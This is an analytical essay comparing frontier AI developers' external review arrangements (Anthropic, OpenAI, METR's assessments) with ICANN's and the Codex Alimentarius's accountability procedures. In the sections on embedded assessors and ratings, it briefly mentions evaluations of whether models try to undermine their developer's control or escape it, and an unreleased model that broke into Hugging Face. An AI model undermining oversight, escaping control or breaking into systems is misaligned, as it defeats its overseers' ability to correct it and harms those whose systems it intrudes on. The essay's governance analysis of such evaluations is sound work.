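Anthropic calls external review an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Its policy requires a full review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge meaningfully whether the company's conclusions were right. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Trust can request an external review at any other time, but the review may be private.

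Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid. Its example of a bad choice is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies.

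Few organisations have the expertise to review an AI company's safety decisions without depending on such companies in some way. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments. Those companies also give METR access to their models for research, so it depends on their cooperation even if it may not need their money.

The World Bank also selects its own reviewers, so selection by the company does not necessarily rule out independent review. Security of tenure is the more important difference. A member of the Bank's Inspection Panel who embarrasses the Bank keeps the job until the term ends, whereas Anthropic can choose a different reviewer for its next report.

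The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, further ways to reduce risk, and whether the public redactions are reasonable. The reviewer can also criticise how Anthropic conducted the process, without disclosing confidential information. The executives have usually approved the report by the time of the review, though Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

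Anthropic also promises to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The check does not cover whether its decisions were good. This is the closest any of the five developers has come to the Inspection Panel's test, but outsiders cannot start the process by filing a complaint, and Anthropic's policy does not commit it to publishing the result.

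### What a compliance review could look like

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the kind of lapse that such a check might catch but that a reviewer could not find by reading only the policy. Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had not run on these chats for about eleven months, up to April 2026.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out six design questions for these reviews: how much the reviewer should see, who does the review, how to measure compliance, what to publish, what happens after a breach and when to hold the review. It suggests three packages of answers.

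| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and experts on the subject |
| What do they see? | Documents on how the company is meant to run | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
| How do they measure compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a full list of controls |
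| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What follows a breach? | No delay | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in all key areas |
| When? | As needed | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would give outsiders almost no power over the outcome, since a company could fail the review, announce that it had taken place and carry on. The other two have some power because a breach can delay the company's work. Anthropic's annual check has the same timing as these two, but its policy does not specify the consequences of a breach.

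Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because people work more carefully when they know an auditor is coming. Employees also sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not told senior management. Published reviews would help competitors too. For example, Anthropic's duties to delay development depend on what it knows about its rivals' safeguards, and the reviews could supply some of the evidence it lacks.

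Giving outside reviewers access also creates risks. The paper cites research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and a leak of model weights could lead to a catastrophe. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping sensitive documents in a reading room and logging which files a reviewer opens, as other industries do. Reviews also cost money and take staff time, and a careless review could create a false sense of security.

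### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has let outside researchers work in its offices, which goes further than a reading room. In September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought it fell far short of the promise.

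Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms for an outside assessment. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

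The assessors have different conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve individual staff members. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence of its independence. OpenAI's protocols for all assessors provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

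A dispute over access or redactions goes to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take its concerns directly to the committee.

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased at the time. The committee will still receive the complete findings. The Inspection Panel is similar in that it has no power of its own but reports to a board that does.

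Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important in an interview, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that evidence was missing.

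### The automated-research threshold

METR has the longest record of reviewing Anthropic's safety claims, and the terms of its reviews have varied considerably. In a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

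METR's most important reviews concern the danger from automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. In an updated review, METR anticipated changes to the public report. METR has no formal power, but it apparently persuaded Anthropic to revise its argument.

Anthropic also reworded the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, models can reach the threshold in two ways. One is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

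The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For this to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice both its fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. For example, if a normal year's gains in computing power and algorithms together have the same effect as multiplying computing power by 9, doubling the rate would mean a year's gains have the same effect as multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9).

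On 14 August, five weeks after the new wording took effect, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

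METR learned of the difference because Anthropic gave it the private version. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic also gave it scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and let it interview researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that calling this roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

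METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, covered a more recent period. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One combined benchmark score gave a figure of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October.

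Readers cannot fully check these conclusions. METR could state them freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable explanation, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the danger worse, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's explanation, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal.

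*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much an informed reader could conclude without the redacted material. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the full version. Writing in a personal capacity on 6 November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

Four days later, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and made the statement in a securities filing that had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing. In the original, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.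 On 10 November it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company explained that the determination reflected how fast its work was advancing overall and what it expected later models to do, not its observations of the models it already had.

A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, stating that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

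### Does meeting the threshold trigger a review?

The answer matters because an external reviewer would see nearly all of the next Risk Report, possibly including the forecasts behind the determination. But the policy's wording leaves the answer unclear.

On a literal reading, Anthropic does not yet have to commission a review. A model is highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold", and the filing names no such model. Anthropic's duty to delay development when it has a clear lead covers models that it "will imminently develop". The clause on external review has no similar wording, which suggests that it does not cover expected models.

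The purpose of the clause supports the opposite reading. Dramatic acceleration is a property of a company's research, not of any single model. If Anthropic could meet the threshold through acceleration without ever having a highly capable model, half of the definition would never lead to mandatory review. Yet the policy describes the threshold as intended to reflect the definition of highly capable models. It would make more sense to count the models driving the acceleration as highly capable, although a forecast about future models does not identify them.

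Another passage appears to support review but does not settle the matter. Among its plans for this threshold, Anthropic lists Risk Reports "subject to external review by at least one" expert and disinterested party, without limiting this to heavily redacted reports. But in a footnote, Anthropic explains that the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no new ones.

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer, decides how to interpret the policy. The second condition depends less on one person because, under its wording, any of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can deem a report significantly redacted. The Trust could also request a review, which would make the argument unnecessary. Under rules like the Inspection Panel's, two people who feared harm could have taken the question to someone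 outside this group.

Anthropic's next regular Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, so any duty would apply to that report. In its November filing, the company was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

### Ratings for review

None of the five frameworks gives affected outsiders a right to demand a review. Most external review is voluntary, although OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general give its internal committee firmer backing. The ratings for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are provisional. Google DeepMind and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape control.

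| Developer | Rating | Why | Who can demand a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly meets it | Has detailed rules for external review and has accepted published criticism; reviewers cannot make it act | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no outsider |
| OpenAI | Partly meets it | Has a board committee that can halt releases; outside assessors have limited access and cannot publish on internal-only models | The board and its committee, but no outsider |
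| Google DeepMind | Partly meets it | Uses outside testers and joined METR's pilot; the authority of its internal councils is unclear | No outsider |
| Meta | Barely meets the middle grade | Joined METR's pilot; its Oversight Board has no apparent role in AI releases | No outsider |
| xAI | Does not appear to meet it | No sign of a published outside review of a release decision | No outsider |

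## What does ICANN's experience show?

Unlike the five AI developers, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit in California, lets affected outsiders demand an independent review. It has done so since the early 2000s, and since 2016 it has agreed to be bound by the result.

ICANN coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Every web address ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .uk, and ICANN manages the root, the master list of these endings. A company that wants to run a new generic domain needs a contract with ICANN. Ordinary users can't reach sites on a domain that isn't in the root.

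### How a Californian non-profit got the job

Until 1998 a small group of American computer scientists managed the domain name system under contracts with the US government. By the late 1990s the internet had become international, but the US Commerce Department did not want to hand the system to an intergovernmental body. It transferred the work to the newly founded ICANN and kept the final say over additions to the root. ICANN was set up in California, apparently because Jon Postel, the best known of the scientists, lived and worked there. A review panel recounted this history in a 2010 decision, which ICANN (2016) filed as an exhibit in another case.

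Governments advise ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which any national government can join, but no government official can be a director. Kingsbury and colleagues observed that governments had gained considerable power since reforms in 2002, often through this committee. If ICANN's board acts against the committee's advice, it must explain why. When no government has formally objected to the advice, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it and must then look for a solution that both sides can accept.

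The United States gave up its oversight role on 1 October 2016, and new bylaws took effect the same day. They state that ICANN has no regulatory authority from any government. The 2010 panel, however, had written that the United States had given ICANN regulatory authority "of vast dimension and pervasive global reach". In practice ICANN regulates through contracts, which companies sign because there is only one root.

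### The accountability machinery

The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) require ICANN to use notice and comment for any policy that would substantially affect third parties or the operation of the internet. ICANN must announce the proposal and the reasons for it at least 21 days before the board acts. People can comment, read other comments and reply to them. After it acts, the board must publish its rationale and each director's vote. ICANN's written rules therefore fully meet the standard of participation.

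Someone who objects to what ICANN has done has several options.

| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | People in the ICANN community who believe it treated them unfairly | An official whom the board appoints and can dismiss only by a three-quarters vote | Mediation or a report to the board |
| Reconsideration request | Anyone whom a decision by the board or staff has materially harmed | The board, after one of its committees makes a recommendation | The board changes the decision |
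| Independent Review Process | Anyone who suffers direct harm from a breach of the bylaws or articles of incorporation | Three outside panellists | A binding ruling that a court can enforce |
| Empowered Community | Five bodies that represent network operators, domain businesses, users and governments | The five bodies, under voting rules in the bylaws | Removal of directors, or rejection of a budget or bylaw change |

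ICANN normally covers the administrative costs of reconsideration, and the board must decide within 135 days. Although the board is still judging its own conduct, the committee's recommendation must address every argument in the request, which is more than any of the AI developers promises its critics.

The Independent Review Process doesn't have that weakness. The panel examines the facts afresh, though it can't replace the board's reasonable business judgement with its own. The bylaws call for a standing panel of at least seven experts, who serve five-year terms and can lose their seats only for misconduct such as corruption. In each case, ICANN and the complainant each choose one panellist, and those two choose the third.

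The Empowered Community can remove every member of ICANN's board except the president. But BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* explains that an individual can start some of the Community's procedures only by petitioning one of the five bodies that make it up, under that body's own rules.

ICANN's board also can't weaken the most important protections on its own. According to Digital Watch, the reconsideration process is among the "Fundamental Bylaws", which change only if the Empowered Community agrees. In a letter of 3 July 2026, the Empowered Community (2026) approved the board's amendments to other Fundamental Bylaws, proposed two months earlier. Anthropic, by comparison, can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect.

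Proposals to weaken the protections still arise. A 2024 proposal would have allowed limits on access to the review procedures. The ICANN Business Constituency's *BC comment on Proposed Limit of Access to Accountability Mechanisms* (2024) objected that this would set a "dangerous precedent". In February 2026, ICANN (2026) asked for comments on suspending its duty to start certain periodic reviews. Outsiders could object to both proposals before anything changed.

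### The .xxx case

ICM Registry applied in 2004 to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN was accepting only domains that served a clearly defined community, and its outside evaluators did not think .xxx did. The board gave ICM another chance and in June 2005 voted 6–3 to negotiate a contract. Several governments, including the United States, then raised objections. The board reconsidered whether ICM represented a real community, and in March 2007 it rejected the application.

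ICM filed for independent review in June 2008, the first time anyone had used the process. In February 2010 the panel ruled two to one for ICM. It found that the board had already accepted in 2005 that ICM met the criteria, and that reopening the question was inconsistent with ICANN's documented policy. The second finding is much like the rule in *Accardi* that an official must follow a regulation until he changes it. The panel did not accuse the directors of bad faith or blame them for listening to governments.

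The panel also refused to defer to the board's judgement, partly because ICANN had so much more power than an ordinary non-profit. The dissenting judge warned that anyone with a grievance could now second-guess the board. But all three panellists agreed that their decision was only advice. ICANN's board chose to accept the main findings in June 2010. It approved a contract in March 2011, seven years after ICM had applied, according to the progress notes attached to its resolution (ICANN, 2010).

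### The .africa and .amazon cases

DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA), a Mauritian non-profit with its main office in Nairobi, applied for .africa in 2012. It competed with ZACR, a South African company that the African Union had selected. In April 2013 the governments' committee advised, without any formal objection, that DCA's application should not proceed. ICANN accepted the advice in June and turned down DCA's request for reconsideration six weeks after receiving it.

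DCA filed for independent review that October. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015) records that ICANN refused to put the competing application on hold. According to DCA, ICANN signed a contract with ZACR in March 2014, the day after DCA asked it not to. DCA then made an emergency request, and more than six weeks later the panel ordered ICANN to stop processing applications for .africa until the case ended. ICANN kept the domain out of the root in the meantime.

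A standing panel could have heard the emergency request, but ICANN had never set one up and gave the panel no explanation.

Unlike the .xxx panel, this one held that its decisions were binding. ICANN had made every applicant give up the right to go to court, so if the review were only advisory, an applicant could win and ICANN could ignore the result. The panel thought ICANN should at least have warned applicants of this before they started an expensive case.

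In July 2015 the panel ruled for DCA. ICANN's *Independent Review Panel Finds in Favor of DCA Trust* (2015) lists among the panel's main concerns that the governments gave no reasons for their advice and that ICANN did not ask for any. The bylaws required the board to give reasons when it rejected the governments' advice, which made even unexplained advice easier to accept than to reject. A week after the ruling, ICANN (2015) announced that it would resume evaluating DCA's application.

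African governments had a great deal at stake, and Murphy (2015) reported in the trade publication Domain Incite that the African Union Commission had called the process "dysfunctional". Like Accardi, DCA had won the right to a proper procedure but still lost. It failed the evaluation because it lacked enough support from African governments, and ZACR's domain went live in 2017.

Amazon's application for .amazon followed a similar course. Brazil and Peru objected to a company controlling the name of their region, the governments' committee advised against the application, and ICANN rejected it in 2014. Three years later a panel ruled that ICANN's board should have judged for itself whether there were good public policy reasons to refuse, but the panel could not award Amazon the domain. ICANN approved the application in 2019, after long talks between the company and South American governments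 had failed to produce an agreement.

### Who can use the process?

ICANN accepted the rulings in all three cases, although before 2016 it maintained that it did not have to. Under the current bylaws, the board can still vote to reject a ruling if it gives its reasons publicly, but the complainant can then ask a court to enforce the ruling. Panels mainly rule on whether ICANN broke its own rules, and they still cannot decide who gets a domain.

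A review can be very expensive. The Register (2010) reported that ICM spent $3.5 million, about nine times its first estimate, and that ICANN expected its own costs to exceed $2 million. Because ICANN lost, it also had to pay the panel's fees and expenses of about $478,000. *ICANN Accountability Deficits Revealed in .AFRICA Panel Ruling*, by NCUC, a group of non-commercial internet users, puts the costs ICANN had to cover in the DCA case at more than $400,000. DCA had to pay its own lawyers even though it won.

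The .xxx and .africa reviews each took more than 20 months from filing to final decision. The bylaws now set a target of six months. ICANN pays to run the process, but each side normally pays its own legal costs. The bylaws also require ICANN to look for ways to help non-profits and others who could not otherwise take part.

All three complainants wanted a domain for themselves. A parent who feared that .xxx would expose children to pornography would have struggled to prove direct harm from a broken bylaw, let alone raise $3.5 million. If an AI developer copied ICANN's rules on who may complain, it would probably have to hear a virologist blocked by a filter, but not someone who feared a future pandemic, because only the virologist could point to a specific decision and a specific harm.

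### What an AI developer could copy

ICANN controls a single resource that other organisations need, and its bylaws bar it from competing with the domain businesses its policies affect. A frontier developer controls only its own product, competes with other developers and has no contract with most of the people it puts at risk. Some of ICANN's procedures would still work for such a company.

A developer could write a few procedural duties into its corporate charter or bylaws, agree in advance to binding review and give an independent body a veto over changes. Anthropic's board already consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the company's policy, so giving the Trust a veto would be a fairly small formal step. Investors might resist, a problem ICANN did not face because it has no shareholders. A developer would also have to decide who could enforce the duties. ICANN could give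 that job to organised groups that already took part in its work, but the potential victims of an AI catastrophe have no such groups.

A standing panel would also work without a monopoly. Its members would have the security of tenure that Anthropic's external reviewers lack. A frontier developer could easily afford a panel, but the delay would matter. Even ICANN's six-month target is as long as the maximum interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports.

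The power to issue emergency orders would therefore matter most. Under ICANN's bylaws, a single panellist can pause a decision if the complainant faces harm that no later ruling could repair, raises at least serious questions about the decision, and would clearly suffer more if it went ahead than ICANN would from waiting. The release of a dangerous model's weights could easily meet the first condition, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The .africa case suggests appointing the panellists before anyone needs them.

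The easiest procedure to copy is the ICANN board's duty to explain why it departs from advice, which is similar to Meta's duty to answer its Oversight Board's recommendations. The .africa and .amazon cases are a good argument for also requiring an explanation when a board follows advice. Otherwise a company could accept a convenient recommendation from a friendly adviser without examining it.

### What depends on ICANN's monopoly

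ICANN can wait for a ruling because no competitor can act in the meantime. For example, no one else could add .africa to the root while that case was under way. A panel that paused one AI developer's model could not stop that developer's competitors, so a better review procedure would not solve the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause.

ICANN's monopoly also gives people a reason to take part. A business that depends on the root has to deal with ICANN, so it has reason to send staff to meetings year after year. An AI customer who dislikes a developer's rules has less reason to take part, because they can often switch to a competitor. A health ministry worried about engineered diseases can't protect its population by switching developers, and would have to follow a separate consultation at every one.

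ICANN could also require every applicant for a domain to use its review process instead of the courts. An AI developer could put a similar term in its contracts with customers, but people who had never signed one would keep whatever right they had to sue. The developer would therefore get less in return for accepting binding review.

The 2016 reforms came when ICANN needed other people's agreement. The United States was about to give up its oversight, and governments, businesses and users wanted something to replace it. Frontier developers already control their models, so outsiders have much less to bargain with.

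## What does the Codex Alimentarius show?

Unlike ICANN, the Codex Alimentarius Commission cannot withhold something that companies need. It publishes food standards, such as how much of a pesticide may remain on an apple, and for three decades any government could decline to apply them. The standards gained legal weight in 1995, when a new trade treaty referred to them. A company's safety framework can gain legal weight in a similar way when a legislature bases a law on it.

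### Eight steps to a standard

Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the early 1960s to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Under their *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023), any country that belongs to either agency can join, and each member country has one vote. The EU is also a member and can cast the votes of whichever of its member states are present. International industry and consumer groups can attend as observers but cannot vote. Kingsbury and colleagues classed Codex as a public-private hybrid because such groups play a large part in its work.

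A standard normally goes through eight steps:

1. The Commission decides that it wants a standard and gives the work to a committee.
2. The secretariat arranges for someone to write a proposed draft.
3. Governments and interested international organisations comment on it.
4. The committee considers the comments and may revise the text.
5. The Commission decides whether to accept it as a draft standard.
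6. Governments and organisations comment again.
7. The committee considers the new comments.
8. The Commission adopts the standard, sends it back or holds it at this step.

The Commission can skip the second round of comments by a two-thirds vote. It must make every effort to reach consensus on a standard, but if that fails, it can adopt the standard by a simple majority of the votes cast. The process can take several years, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts*. The Commission normally meets only once a year, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

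### Separating the science from the decision

Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Before the Commission could limit how much of it may remain in meat, a separate committee of scientists, known as JECFA, had to assess the danger. The WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* describes JECFA as a group of independent experts that the two UN agencies convene.

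JECFA estimates how much of a drug a person could consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. For ractopamine, it estimated one microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for an adult who weighs 60 kilograms. JECFA then recommends limits on residues in food that should keep people's intake below that amount. The limit for muscle meat was 10 micrograms per kilogram, so this adult would have to eat six kilograms a day to reach 60 micrograms. The limits for liver and kidney were higher. Government delegates on the Commission then decide whether to adopt the limits.

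The Codex Alimentarius separates risk assessment from risk management. This makes it harder for a government that wants to sell more pork to influence the scientific assessment, and it keeps toxicologists from deciding how much risk everyone else should accept.

In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to assess another growth drug, zilpaterol, arguing that the EU would block any resulting standard. The American delegation's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (USDA, 2012) records that the FAO's lawyer advised the Commission to follow its consistent practice of assessing drugs that met its criteria, and the Commission did so.

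The science is still open to dispute despite the separation. JECFA relies heavily on data from the companies that make the drugs. The EU's food safety agency objected in 2009 that the human evidence on ractopamine came from a study of only six men. In 2012 the United States and the EU jointly warned that the expert committees needed more money, and raised the possibility of accepting non-government funding. AI companies' external reviewers face similar problems because they need the developer's data and sometimes its support.

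A frontier developer's own staff assess a model, and its own executives decide whether to release it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a separate assessment, but they came after Anthropic's own assessment.

The developer also writes the test for its own models, whereas JECFA's experts assess drug residues under a standing Codex policy that they do not write themselves. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research five weeks before publishing a report on whether its models had reached it. The new wording may well have been better, but an outside assessor with a fixed test would have left less room for suspicion.

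### How trade law gave the standards force

In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding on member countries (Hansard, 1995). This was true but incomplete, because the World Trade Organization had opened that January, and its founding agreements included a treaty on food safety.

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* names Codex as the source of international food safety standards, and governments must base their own measures on those standards where they exist. If a measure conforms to the standard, WTO law treats it as necessary to protect health and presumes it lawful. A government may set stricter rules than Codex, but it needs a scientific justification or a proper risk assessment to support its chosen level of protection. An exporting country that suspects a stricter rule is hurting its trade can demand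 an explanation.

The treaty also requires a kind of notice and comment between countries. If a government plans a rule that differs substantially from the international standard and may significantly affect trade, it must announce the rule early and consider other countries' comments. In an urgent health crisis, it can act first, but it must notify the other countries immediately and still consider their comments.

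The United States soon used the treaty to challenge the EU's 1988 ban on growth hormones in farm animals, in a WTO dispute over beef. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the EU because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. It also held that governments do not have to copy Codex limits. The EU kept its ban, and the WTO allowed the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. A Codex standard therefore does not force a country to change its law, but it can make a stricter law expensive to keep.

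This treaty puts pressure on governments that protect their people more than Codex recommends, but little on those that protect them less. If trade law ever gave an AI safety standard the same status, a weak standard could make it harder for cautious countries to require more.

### Votes on hormones and ractopamine

Once the standards had legal consequences, governments had more reason to fight over them. Six months after the treaty took effect, the Codex Alimentarius Commission had to decide on limits for five growth hormones in beef. The EU wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year. The table combines counts from the Commission's report of its 1995 session with 2012 counts from USDA and WHO.

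| Year | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Postpone the decision on the hormone limits? | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Adopt the hormone limits? | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Postpone the decision on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises milk yields? | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| 2012 | Vote on ractopamine by secret ballot? | 92 | 41 | Not given |
| 2012 | Proceed to a vote on adopting the ractopamine limits? | 68 | 64 | Not given |
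| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits? | 69 | 67 | 7 |

Counting abstentions, fewer than half of the votes in either adoption ballot were in favour of the limits.

The 1995 argument was partly about what should count as a reason. The EU wanted more room for considerations other than health, while its opponents wanted to decide on the available science. At the same session, the Commission adopted four principles on the role of science despite the EU's opposition. One of them lets countries that agree on the health question but disagree about other matters decline to apply a standard without necessarily blocking its adoption. This was a sensible compromise for voluntary standards, but declining to apply one had just become riskier.

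The United States had asked for the secret ballot on hormones. The European Community's observer protested that secrecy contradicted the Codex Commission's promise of more transparency, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Several European governments distanced themselves from the warning. In 2012 the EU itself asked for a secret ballot. Secrecy may protect a small country from pressure by a large trading partner, but it also keeps citizens from knowing how their government voted. ICANN's bylaws, by comparison, require it to publish each director's vote.

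Ractopamine split the members along similar lines. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India and Russia alongside European countries as opponents. USDA, which was on the winning side, attributed the opposition mainly to non-scientific consumer concerns. Even the American delegation thought voting should be a rare exception. According to the pig-farming website 3tres3 (2012), the EU's ministers formally regretted that a two-vote margin had decided an international standard.

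Refusing to vote also has drawbacks. The Commission put off a decision on the milk hormone in 1995 and was still holding the standard at Step 8 twenty years later. By then JECFA had assessed the hormone three times, and DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) describes another "mammoth debate" that ended without a decision. Requiring broad agreement can let a determined group block a standard indefinitely, which would be a serious problem in a field that moves as fast as AI.

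A developer's framework avoids both the narrow votes and the deadlock because one company decides. California's legislators voted for a law that makes large developers follow their published frameworks, but no government voted on the thresholds in those frameworks. Ghana called for the 2012 vote on ractopamine, and its vote counted as much as America's. Ghana has no comparable way to force a decision on when an AI model is too dangerous to release.

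### Who fills the seats?

Governments are formally equal at Codex meetings, but industry had far more representatives there than public-interest groups did when the National Food Alliance, a British campaign group, counted participants between 1989 and 1991. About a quarter represented industry and about 1% represented public-interest groups. These figures are old, and attendance does not measure influence.

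Companies can also take part through national delegations. According to USDA, the American delegation in 2012 had 24 members, including eight non-governmental advisers, some of whom may have come from universities or consumer groups. The drug makers' international federation had an interest in the outcome. In HealthforAnimals' *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012), it welcomed the ractopamine decision on the last day of the session.

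Consumer groups have had a harder time. In 1995 Consumers International submitted a paper on how to involve consumers more. The Commission praised it but ran out of time to discuss it in detail. The group replied that the session had improved neither transparency nor consumers' confidence.

Attendance has grown from 77 countries at the 1991 session (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1991) to 144 member countries in 2012. But under the 2023 manual, the Codex budget generally does not pay for delegates' travel, except for executive committee members from developing countries. A separate trust fund helps some poorer countries take part. Countries that host a technical committee pay for it and appoint its chair, which favours those that can afford to host. The Turkish Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry lists Canada, France, the Netherlands, China, the United States and Australia among the hosts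 of food safety committees.

Developing countries do not all want the same thing. In the 1995 roll-call vote on postponing the hormone limits, India, Kenya and Algeria sided with the EU, while Ghana, Tanzania and Thailand sided with the United States. An AI developer that invited one developing country to speak for the rest would miss such disagreements.

### Six principles for an international standard

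A separate WTO treaty, on technical barriers to trade, calls for governments to base many product rules on international standards but does not list the bodies that may write those standards. In November 2000 the committee that oversees the treaty agreed on six principles for developing them. Weiss (2016) explains that under this decision a standard is international because of the process used to develop it, not the name of the body that developed it.

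The WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) gives the principles in full. They apply to international standards bodies, not individual developers, so using them to judge safety frameworks is an analogy. They still show how much a framework would have to change before governments could reasonably treat it as an international standard.

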